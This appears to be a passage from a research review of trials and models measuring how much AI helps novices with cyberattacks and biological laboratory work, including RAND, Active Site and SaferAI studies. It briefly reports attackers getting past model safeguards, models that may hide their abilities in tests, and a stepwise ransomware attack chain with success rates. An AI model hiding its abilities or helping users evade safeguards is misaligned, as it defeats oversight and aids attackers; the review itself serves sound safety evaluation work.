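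It is hard to keep a control group from using AI because nearly everyone can use a chatbot. One interviewee pointed out that patients in the control group of a drug trial probably cannot get the drug, but the control group in an AI trial can open a website. If some of them do, the two groups become more alike and the measured uplift shrinks. Participants with AI access can also share what they learned from it with the control group. Prizes for success give participants something like an attacker's motivation, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat. Short, supervised sessions avoid much of this, but they are less like a real attack, which could last for weeks.

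Participants also know whether they have AI, so some of the difference between groups may arise because those with AI expect it to help and try harder. Researchers can hide from scorers which group each participant was in, but this removes only part of the problem. The influence of expectations may not be a flaw in the case of RAND's "onboarding" effect, since an attacker who continues because a chatbot encouraged them is a real concern whether or not its advice is good.

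A trial also covers only a few of the routes an attacker could take, and one interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. Interviewees suggested building shared libraries of tasks and scoring individual steps, which would help when nobody completes the whole chain. RAND similarly recommends common benchmarks and a focus on bottlenecks where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Another proposal is to try out tasks on AI agents before recruiting people. RAND later did something close to this, although Paskov and colleagues see agents as a complement to human participants, not a replacement.

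Interviewees also proposed using the staggered release of new products as a natural experiment, comparing people who get a model early with those who get it later. This avoids the need to recruit participants. The method would be harder to use for cybercrime, because someone would have to work out which models were used in which attacks. RAND has proposed a widely accessible database of AI misuse and malicious cyber activity, which might help.

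Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 experts for the interviews, and 16 agreed to take part, 14 of them at US institutions and only one at an AI company. The interviews are better evidence of the problems than of the solutions, because many of the solutions are suggestions that nobody has compared in practice. Several also require developers and researchers to cooperate, which no single team can arrange.

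### Targets that do not fight back

Sperisen and colleagues criticize their own test for using passive, vulnerable systems, and say future assessments will probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. This criticism applies very differently to the two RAND studies.

The lack of defenders is a fairly weak criticism of the first trial. Nearly all participants failed the harder chains with nobody trying to stop them, and a security team is unlikely to have made those chains easier, so the missing defenders do not weaken the finding that these people could not complete them with these chatbots. The criticism may be stronger for the easiest chain. Some of the novices who finished it with AI might have set off alarms in a real company, so the 18-point gain may not carry over to a defended target.

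The criticism applies much more strongly to the retest, because a perfect score on a passive target could fall a long way on a defended one. In experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the best AI defenders completely stopped an AI attacker on some networks. RAND's tests also leave out the help defenders get from AI. If AI improves both attackers and defenders, a test that includes only attackers will overstate the overall change.

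Still, many real targets are poorly defended. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report to Congress by the US government's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign in February 2026. The attacker reportedly used credentials stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. A passive, vulnerable test system is a reasonable model of such a device. However, the stolen credentials are a complementary asset that a trial of skill and effort leaves out.

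Sperisen and colleagues limit their main warning to unpatched systems, which lack the fixes for known flaws. They think it is reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many of these systems or will be able to very soon. The retest and the reported break-ins support this claim reasonably well, but they provide much less support for a claim about companies with a competent security team. News reports of successful attacks also don't show how many other attacks failed.

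Passivity and vulnerability are also separate weaknesses in a test. Zorz reports that AISI hardened Zero Energy but left it passive, and two OpenAI models still broke through it. Hardening alone may therefore not be enough to make a test demanding again. Adding human or AI defenders who respond to the attack would be more realistic, but Sperisen and colleagues warn that such tests are considerably more complex and expensive to build. The results would also depend on the defenders' skill, so an assessor would have to specify the defender as carefully as the attacker.

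## Uplift trials in biology and their criticisms

Cyber trials take place entirely on computers, so researchers can supply most of what the tasks require as software. A biology trial with practical work needs a laboratory, equipment and materials, and few researchers have run one. Most tests of whether AI could help with a biological attack therefore use written questions.

### Why a high written score may not carry over

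By early 2025 models were beating specialists on such questions. METR cites OpenAI's o3, which outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a novice with the same model might still fail in a laboratory. Experts write the test questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong or incomplete. The tests also leave out manual skill and visual judgements, which a demonstration may teach better than text.

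Newer tests address part of this problem by giving models messy data from real laboratories. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental results. OpenAI says earlier tests, built around charts and images chosen for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday work.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), from the start-up Gamow Labs, asked models to choose the next experiment. It took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, showed each model only what the laboratory knew at the time, and scored the model's choice against what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. Models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge.

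An expert could often supply such a hint but a novice probably could not, so a model's knowledge may help some users much more than others. A written test score does not show this difference. However, LabBench has only 20 tasks, and a laboratory's actual decision may not have been the only good one.

### What a trial has to supply

Researchers have to remove other reasons for failure before they can measure how much a model helps with laboratory work. They give participants premises, equipment and materials, because many would never start if they had to find their own, and researchers would then learn little about the model. They also provide safety training and supervision.

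Designers of uplift trials also have to decide what to withhold from participants. Hong and colleagues gave participants a goal for each task but no method and no instructions for the equipment. Participants chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. A written method would have made the tasks easier, but it would have removed much of the work a model could help with.

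The tasks have to be harmless stand-ins. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) put safety first among their requirements and insist that no likely mistake should create a hazard. They also want the equipment to match the threat model. A trial meant to represent a lone amateur, for example, should not depend on expensive software. These requirements can conflict, since the safest task may be easier than anything a real attacker would attempt.

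### Active Site's laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran their trial for Active Site, a research nonprofit, from June to August 2025. It is the largest randomized trial so far of whether AI helps novices with complex laboratory work, and it produced the null result mentioned at the start. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

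All participants received four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a low-risk virus that cannot replicate by itself. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the model group (5.2%) completed all three. The model group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the model cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or raising them to about two and a half times as high.

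The results for individual tasks, including a warm-up and an extension, look better for the models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, gives these success rates:

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
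| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of the differences is statistically significant in the full sample. The difference in growing cells comes closest to significance, and it is significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The model group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks that followed the warm-up into 22 steps and found the model group ahead on 21. (Active Site counts 16 of 17 in its summary.) This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Somebody who never starts a task misses every step in it, so a modest lead at the beginning can carry through to the end.

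To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated an improvement of 1.42 times for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the AI models helped at all. For all three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they already knew that few people had finished, so the result is best treated as a hypothesis for the next trial to test. The upper limit may be the most useful finding, since it makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely.

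By week eight, participants with models thought them less helpful than they had in week two, while participants without models had become more convinced that one would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

A computer-based study of models from about the same time found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some with AI and some without. The team worked mainly at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization.

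Ten of the study's participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and programming experience, and mostly did one long coding task each, either with or without models.

Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those with models, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. It labels the interval an odds ratio, and the underlying figures suggest that 4.16 is one too, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The improvement is large, but people with models still got most of the problems wrong.

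The novices also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. On a virology test, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The experts did better on the fourth set, a molecular biology test, scoring 33% to the novices' 25%. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, which may explain some of the novices' lead. The virology and molecular biology comparisons also rest on the ten non-scientists.

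Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology exercise, on which those with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper for this exercise, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for it, a task models do well. If so, the materials the researchers supplied affected how much uplift they could find. They cannot be sure, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this exercise.

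### How both results can hold

The two confidence intervals do not quite overlap, as one ends at 2.62 and the other starts at 2.63. One is for a ratio of rates and the other for a ratio of odds, but the two measures are nearly the same when success is as rare as it was in the laboratory. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. The choice of models doesn't explain much of it either, because both studies used systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.

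The simplest explanation is that the tasks differed. In the computer-based study, a model could supply an answer that the participant only had to recognize and copy, whereas in the laboratory somebody had to carry out the answer by hand and then get every later step right. Active Site points out that the chance of finishing all three core tasks is the product of the chances of finishing each, so a low chance on one task can cancel a gain on another. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the two studies, likewise concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

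Lack of manual skill is only part of the explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, reanalyzes the laboratory trial using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It looks closely at the task of assembling DNA. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set, which is purely a computer problem.

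The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong assembly method. Of the other 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. Poor technique had looked like the main obstacle because the original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen the right materials, and only 12 of those 56 succeeded. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong.

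The models had often given incorrect advice, and according to the reanalysis, models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This weakens the view that the novices failed only because they lacked hands-on skill, but it does not show that better advice would have produced many more successes. The 29 people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, in which case 41% is too high for the others. The internet group did about as well at this task without any advice from a model, so bad advice cannot explain why both groups found the task so hard, though it can explain why the models failed to help.

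### The pilot at Los Alamos

Hong and colleagues cite a few other hands-on laboratory studies, all small or short. In December 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues reported on one such pilot, in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory each attempted a common three-day task with harmless bacteria. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with the model completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one without it.

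With five people in each group, a difference of two could easily be luck. An expert also briefly helped anyone who got stuck, so the success rates do not measure what participants could have done alone. The researchers' observations are more useful than these rates. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could use video and speech, kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model did not do this, but its long answers slowed people down.

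No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The newest evidence comes from tests of models alone and from the reanalysis of the 2025 data.

### Do the participants resemble attackers?

The dispute over whether to test novices or experts in biology is partly practical. Novices are fairly interchangeable, so random assignment produces similar groups. Experts differ greatly, so a trial would need many of them or a different design. One proposal is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with a model and one without, with half the experts using the model first. Each expert's results with the model could then be compared with their own results without it, but those who used the model first would carry anything they learned from it into the second task.

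METR agrees that somebody should start piloting expert trials but expects them to be considerably harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its models significantly improved the plans that PhD biologists wrote, but this too was a written exercise.

The best defence of the novice trials is that they measure how much a model would help one kind of attacker, the novice. They don't show how much it would help someone with partial training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the model's effect on how well participants grew cells, but the participants had too little experience for this to be a good test.

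Participants also lack an attacker's motive, time and colleagues. Active Site paid people by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. They could read online forums, but they could not post questions there, use email or messaging, or study the tasks at home. A determined attacker would do all three and could keep trying for months.

These rules applied to both groups and helped researchers isolate the effect of the models. If participants had been able to ask a scientist for help, the result would have depended partly on the scientist. Critics suggest giving both groups every tool an attacker would have, except the models, which only one group would get. That would preserve the comparison and be more realistic. It would also make the control group stronger, so the measured uplift could be smaller even though more people succeeded in total.

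More time would probably help both groups too. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people often lump together skills of very different difficulty. It says a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while expert judgement, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar failure, takes years. It cites the thousands of students, some still at school, who learn laboratory skills each year.

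The trial partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected for a task thought to depend on tacit knowledge. But only about 6% of all participants finished the three core tasks in eight weeks. Most of the students Jia and colleagues mention have teachers and classmates, which an isolated attacker would not have. Jia and colleagues themselves describe one kind of tacit knowledge as communal, meaning it is held by a group that works together.

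### What a supplied laboratory leaves out

Hong and colleagues state that they excluded acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which a real attacker would have to do. They also simplified some of the tasks and tested them separately, so nobody had to carry one product through from beginning to end. Their results do not show that the successful participants could have set up a working laboratory or completed a whole project.

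The reply is that a trial cannot measure laboratory skills if nobody reaches the laboratory. The result then applies to an attacker who already has premises, equipment and materials, such as a student with access to a university department. For anyone else, the share of participants who finished overestimates the chance of success. The trial could underestimate uplift, because a model might also help with finding suppliers or planning a laboratory, or overestimate it, because those obstacles might stop people with or without a model.

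Acquisition would be difficult to test experimentally because a realistic test would involve real suppliers and could teach participants how to get around suppliers' checks. An assessor can combine a laboratory trial with separate evidence about acquisition, but no single experiment so far covers both.

### Did weak prompting hide the models' ability?

As in the cyber trials, participants may not have got all the help the models could give. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a model might have been able to tell from one whether the cells looked healthy. Some participants barely used the models. The computer-based study suggests the same problem. On its molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49% alone, about twice what novices scored with help.

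But Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. They may have needed to ask better questions, which four hours of general training did not teach them to do. A real novice may be no better at prompting, in which case poor prompting is part of what the trial should measure.

It is unclear how long that will remain true. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models cope much better with badly written prompts. In the computer-based study, people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that some participants rejected good advice. A novice who follows a strong model's advice could soon do better than the 2025 participants without being more skilled.

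Safeguards also complicate the comparison with attackers. Active Site's participants used models without safety filters. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of those with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards do little to reduce misuse, but the figure is based on what participants wrote, not on a direct test of the safeguards.

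### Low success rates and ageing results

The most serious statistical criticism is that too few people succeeded. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks. On that assumption, about 75 people in each group would have been enough. At the rates they saw, the trial could easily have missed a useful effect, because it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

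Scoring individual steps, which Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested, is a partial remedy and can show where participants got stuck. But an attacker gains nothing from completing 20 steps out of 22. A lead in the early steps matters mainly if the participants who were ahead would have finished with more time, and the trial could not establish whether they would have.

Romero-Severson and colleagues, by contrast, thought their task was too easy, because people without AI mostly managed it with some help. They recommend tasks that hardly anyone can complete without a model. Active Site's core tasks came close to that, but the result shows that a task can be so hard that nobody completes it even with a model. Larger pilots would help researchers find a suitable level of difficulty. Romero-Severson and colleagues also propose independent segments, so that people who fail one part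 can still attempt the next. In Active Site's trial, participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus.

They go further and argue that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical significance and focus on describing how people use the models. That makes sense for a trial with ten people, but such descriptions would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model, because an observer can always find some cases where the model helped and others where it misled someone.

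New models also come out faster than trials can be completed and published. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by the end of that year the models they had tested were long out of date. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether current models help novices.

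Some of the trial's findings stay relevant for longer. The internet group's results show how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Novices' unaided performance should change more slowly than the models do, so a future trial can use these results for planning, although it will still need its own control group. A positive result would also have stayed relevant longer than a null one, because later models are usually at least as capable.

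### SecureBio's ranking of evidence

SecureBio proposes a way to combine slow trials with faster tests. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest:

1. Theoretical arguments, which include interviews with experts and lessons from past weapons programmes. They drew early attention and funding to the problem but rarely convince sceptics.
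2. Tests of a model on a computer, from multiple-choice questions to long tasks in a simulated research environment.
3. Real-world uplift studies in a laboratory.
4. Actual incidents and near misses involving AI.

Demonstrations, such as a single alarming conversation with a chatbot, have no rank of their own because SecureBio considers them a way of presenting evidence. Even an incident might not settle the question, because the first attackers to use AI will probably be people who were almost capable without it, and investigators would struggle to prove that the model made the difference.

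Computer tests provide weaker evidence than trials, but like the bottleneck assessments described earlier, they can help to rule out danger if testers have tried hard to bring out the model's abilities. SecureBio warns that a mistaken all-clear does far more harm than a false alarm. The same warning applies to trials. If the tasks are too hard, there are too few participants or the control group has access to AI, readers may conclude that there is no risk when the trial could not have detected one.

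The ranking compares types of evidence, so a poor trial can still provide weaker evidence than a good computer test. SecureBio develops computer tests and has an interest in defending them, but it readily lists their faults, including leaked answers and models that may hide their abilities.

Its most practical proposal is to look for "correlates of uplift", computer tests whose results predict what happens in a laboratory. Researchers would record where a model misled participants, then check whether a newer model makes the same mistakes. The reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, an early attempt at this, compared the advice of newer and older models, but only another trial can show whether better advice leads to more success in the laboratory.

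### Five lessons from a co-author

One of the co-authors of Active Site's trial drew five lessons from it in an article for METR:

- **Trials don't fit release schedules.** Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Researchers should run separate trials about every six months and use them to check the faster tests.
- **Skilled staff are scarcer than money.** The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work.
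- **Other threats need harder trials.** Active Site tested only whether novices could do laboratory work, and studies of expert teams will need new designs.
- **Trials have their own weaknesses.** Nobody yet knows whether they overstate or understate the effect of AI outside the experiment, so they should not be the only evidence.
- **Safeguards should come first.** They take months to develop, and a company that waits for a trial to reveal the danger may have nothing ready.

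The proposal for regular trials depends on releases being reversible. If a later trial finds a problem, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs itself, but it cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

METR and SecureBio disagree somewhat about cost. SecureBio estimates that developing a computer test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, against millions for a large trial. METR estimates that two leading computer tests in biology cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, which makes a trial look less expensive by comparison, and points out that models often beat such tests within months. But researchers can rerun a computer test on each new model for a fraction of the original cost, while repeating a trial takes new participants or at least many more weeks of participants' time, so computer tests remain the only practical way to check every release.

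*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues that accompanied the trial, found that most respondents had expected the models to help more than they did. Of the 65 respondents who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change seems reasonable, because the trial showed that very large effects were unlikely but could easily have missed a moderate one.

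## Turning test results into estimates of real-world risk

A test score or an uplift trial measures performance under the test's conditions. Someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much harm is likely to follow. That depends on how many people would attack, how often they would try and how much damage each successful attack would do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* sets out one of the most detailed published methods for estimating this harm. SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management, led the work with outside cybersecurity specialists. In biology, the main published estimates draw on surveys of experts and forecasters.

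SaferAI argues that capability thresholds don't measure risk. A company that adds safeguards when a model crosses a threshold cannot tell how much those safeguards reduce the expected harm, or whether the reduction is enough.

### SaferAI's formula

The basic calculation is a multiplication:

**Expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success**

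SaferAI measures the harm in US dollars. AI could raise any of the four factors, for example by letting new people attempt an attack or helping an existing gang attempt more.

The chance of success is itself a product, with one term for each step of the attack:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ to sₙ stand for success at each step, and the vertical bar means "given". If an attacker gets into 60% of targets and runs malicious code in half of those, the chance of doing both is 30%. The attack ends if any step fails. Strictly, each probability should account for every earlier step, but the formula uses only the previous one. This simplification is exact if a step can succeed only when all the earlier ones have.

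### From a scenario to an estimate

The first of the method's six steps is to choose scenarios. SaferAI combined types of attacker, target and attack, using RAND's OC levels to classify the attackers. It kept combinations that were common in the past, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. Nine scenarios remained, ranging from phishing by an OC1 amateur to espionage by a state's OC5 unit. Like Google DeepMind's selection of attacks, SaferAI's underrepresents attacks that depend mostly on money or access.

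Next, SaferAI models each scenario using the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, leaving out any tactic whose failure would not stop the attack. It considered mapping every route through one typical network, but networks differ too much and such detailed data are scarce.

The third step is to estimate a baseline, the yearly harm attackers would cause if AI gave them no real help. SaferAI used police and industry data, mostly from years before criminals widely used AI, and had one specialist review each model.

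For the fourth step, SaferAI needed test results that could indicate how much AI helps, so it looked at about two dozen cyber benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, which SaferAI ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report them.

The fifth step links the scores to the formula. SaferAI describes a benchmark task to an expert and asks them to imagine an AI that can solve it and every easier one. The expert then estimates what a factor, such as the number of attackers, would be if criminals had that AI. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

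Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation draws random values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times and calculates the harm each time. This produces a spread of possible harms instead of one number. Each draw uses a single expert's estimates for every factor, so if an expert is pessimistic about several factors, their combined effect carries through to the total.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the same six steps in general form. They intend the steps to cover biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI as well, but have tested them mostly on cyberattacks.

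### A worked example

SaferAI publishes one baseline in full. The attackers are ten-person criminal groups at level OC3, who use ransomware supplied by a larger criminal operation. They break in through a flaw in an internet-facing system, steal the victim's data and encrypt the originals. They target companies with 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

SaferAI starts from an estimated 700 affiliates, the people and groups who carry out attacks with rented ransomware. It assumes that about 200 of them are groups of this kind, that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, and that 40% of the groups that do so both steal and encrypt data. About 29% of attacks begin with this kind of break-in, and applying that share to the groups leaves roughly ten.

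SaferAI estimates attempts per group in three ways. It gets 150 a year from the group's working time, 350 from past numbers of successful attacks, and 400 from the income needed to keep members motivated. It settles on 200, giving most weight to working time. The two higher estimates both assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, so they are not independent of the next factor in the formula.

The table shows the most likely chance of success at each step, assuming the previous step succeeded. The last two columns come from simulated experts, described below. SaferAI did not ask for new estimates where the baseline was already 85% or more.

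| Step | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying targets | 100% | – | – |
| Obtaining tools and infrastructure | 100% | – | – |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | – | – |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
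| Collecting data | 90% | – | – |
| Controlling the attack remotely | 90% | – | – |
| Getting the data out | 85% | – | – |
| Encrypting systems | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The figures in the first column multiply to 6.4%. Each success costs the victim about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this, and ransom for $165,000, on the assumption that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. SaferAI rounds the total to $0.8 million and calculates:

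10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

To check this, SaferAI worked out what the criminals would earn. Each group would take about $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is plausible. If all affiliates earned the same, the total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims worldwide reportedly paid in 2024. The check supports the overall scale but cannot confirm the individual factors, since errors in them could offset each other.

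The simulated experts' answers give a most likely harm of $103 million a year with the best AI of October 2025 (90% range $9 million to $1.7 billion) and $196 million with an AI that solves both benchmarks (90% range $30 million to $2.9 billion). These estimates are the peaks of very lopsided distributions, while the $102 million baseline is the product of single best guesses, so the small gap between $102 million and $103 million doesn't show that AI adds almost nothing.

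### Where the attacker's resources enter

SaferAI settles much of what the attacker owns by choosing the attacker class. An OC3 gang, for example, starts with staff and servers but no access to the target. The baseline covers other assets without listing them, because past attacks come only from groups that managed to get what they needed.

Staffing has its clearest effect on the number of attempts. SaferAI assumes that six of the gang's ten members work on attacks and that an average attempt takes about five person-days. Hardware and software cost only a few thousand dollars a month, so it concludes that money does not limit the number of attempts. An AI that did the skilled work faster could therefore help this gang a good deal, while cheaper equipment would help little.

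SaferAI sets the chance that attackers obtain tools and infrastructure at 100%, because defenders cannot prevent it and no attack would begin without them. It counts a failure to obtain them as fewer attempts, and better tools as a higher chance of success at later steps. This avoids double counting, but it leaves no separate entry for AI that helps attackers acquire resources, so the experts have to remember to include that help in their other estimates.

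When SaferAI's human experts discussed how many new groups AI might create, some argued that the hardest barrier was being accepted as an affiliate, rather than anything technical. The ransomware operation LockBit had asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could manage alone with old, publicly available ransomware code, though victims may not take a threat from an unknown name seriously. The simulated experts also disagreed mainly about whether technical skill or money and organization holds new groups back, a question that a hacking benchmark score does little to settle.

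Stolen access is hard to model for a different reason, because one criminal often steals a password and another uses it. One of the nine scenarios covers brokers who steal and sell passwords, but most of the harm comes later, when a buyer attacks. SaferAI had to make rough assumptions about how often buyers attack, and suggests linking its model of the brokers to a ransomware model.

Finally, all the estimates assume that attackers can use the AI without restrictions. SaferAI proposes adding a factor for the chance that attackers get past the safeguards, but left it out because determined attackers seemed able to get past most safeguards in 2025. The published figures are therefore probably too high for a well-protected model.

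### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI consulted human experts about AI's effect on only one scenario, the ransomware example. It invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. In a modified Delphi study, they gave estimates, discussed them in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, and then estimated again. Each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates with reasons, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. SaferAI says this takes weeks or months, which is probably why most of those invited declined.

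The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement over quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder. They may have disagreed more about quantities partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. The disagreement still matters because the formula multiplies its inputs, so a threefold disagreement about the number of attackers becomes a threefold disagreement about the total harm.

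Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert's estimate for an AI-assisted factor was only a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same number for every level of AI ability. SaferAI also checked whether experts reported more uncertainty when their estimates were far from the group's average. Some clearly did, but for others the two were almost unrelated.

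For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists in place of human experts. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where SaferAI could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. These gaps compound, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

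With human experts, the published results for eight scenarios might have been very different, and probably higher, though that comparison doesn't show which group was right. The simulated experts' estimates were also closer together than the humans', perhaps because all five were the same model with different instructions. Their estimates of how much AI would help attackers were sometimes lower for a more capable AI, as in the table, where the chance of running malicious code falls from 61% to 60%.

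### Uplift in seven of nine scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates that the best AI of October 2025 increases expected harm over the baseline in seven of nine scenarios. It estimates a decrease in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by a top state unit. The simulated experts thought the AI of the time might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But they also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average even when the best guess stays the same. The two decreases may therefore be partly a product of the method, and the same effect may have made some of the seven increases look smaller.

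The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, because the simulated experts predicted that AI would write personalized emails and gather information about victims. Lukošiūtė and Swanda doubted that the difficulty of writing such emails was what limited phishing. Swanda also co-wrote SaferAI's report, so its phishing result may not reflect the view of everyone who worked on it.

No single factor explained the increases across all nine scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. The simulated experts gave reasons that included the risk of attracting the police and a shortage of infrastructure, both of which would limit an attacker however good the AI is.

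SaferAI warns against basing decisions on the exact numbers and considers the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defenses to improve first. That is sensible, but even the comparisons between scenarios depend mostly on simulated experts, whose estimates SaferAI calls experimental.

### Two ageing benchmarks

When SaferAI ran its calculations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 55% of the Cybench tasks Anthropic had tested it on. The best published score on BountyBench's flaw-finding tasks was 12.5%, from an OpenAI system using the o3 model. SaferAI already suspected that the BountyBench score was too low, because the public leaderboard did not include newer models.

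Both scores are now more than a year old, and models have improved greatly since, as the results on Zero Energy show. Those results cannot be converted into Cybench or BountyBench scores, but the best models are probably now much closer to SaferAI's "saturated" level, where AI solves even the hardest tasks in both benchmarks, than to its 2025 state-of-the-art level. The saturated estimates, which are generally higher, are therefore more relevant to present risk.

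Saturation also limits how long the method remains useful. Once a model solves every task, the benchmark cannot distinguish it from a much better one, and the estimated harm stops rising. SaferAI chose benchmarks that models had not yet solved, which left the estimates some room to rise. Replacing these benchmarks means asking the experts for new estimates, because each estimate refers to a particular task.

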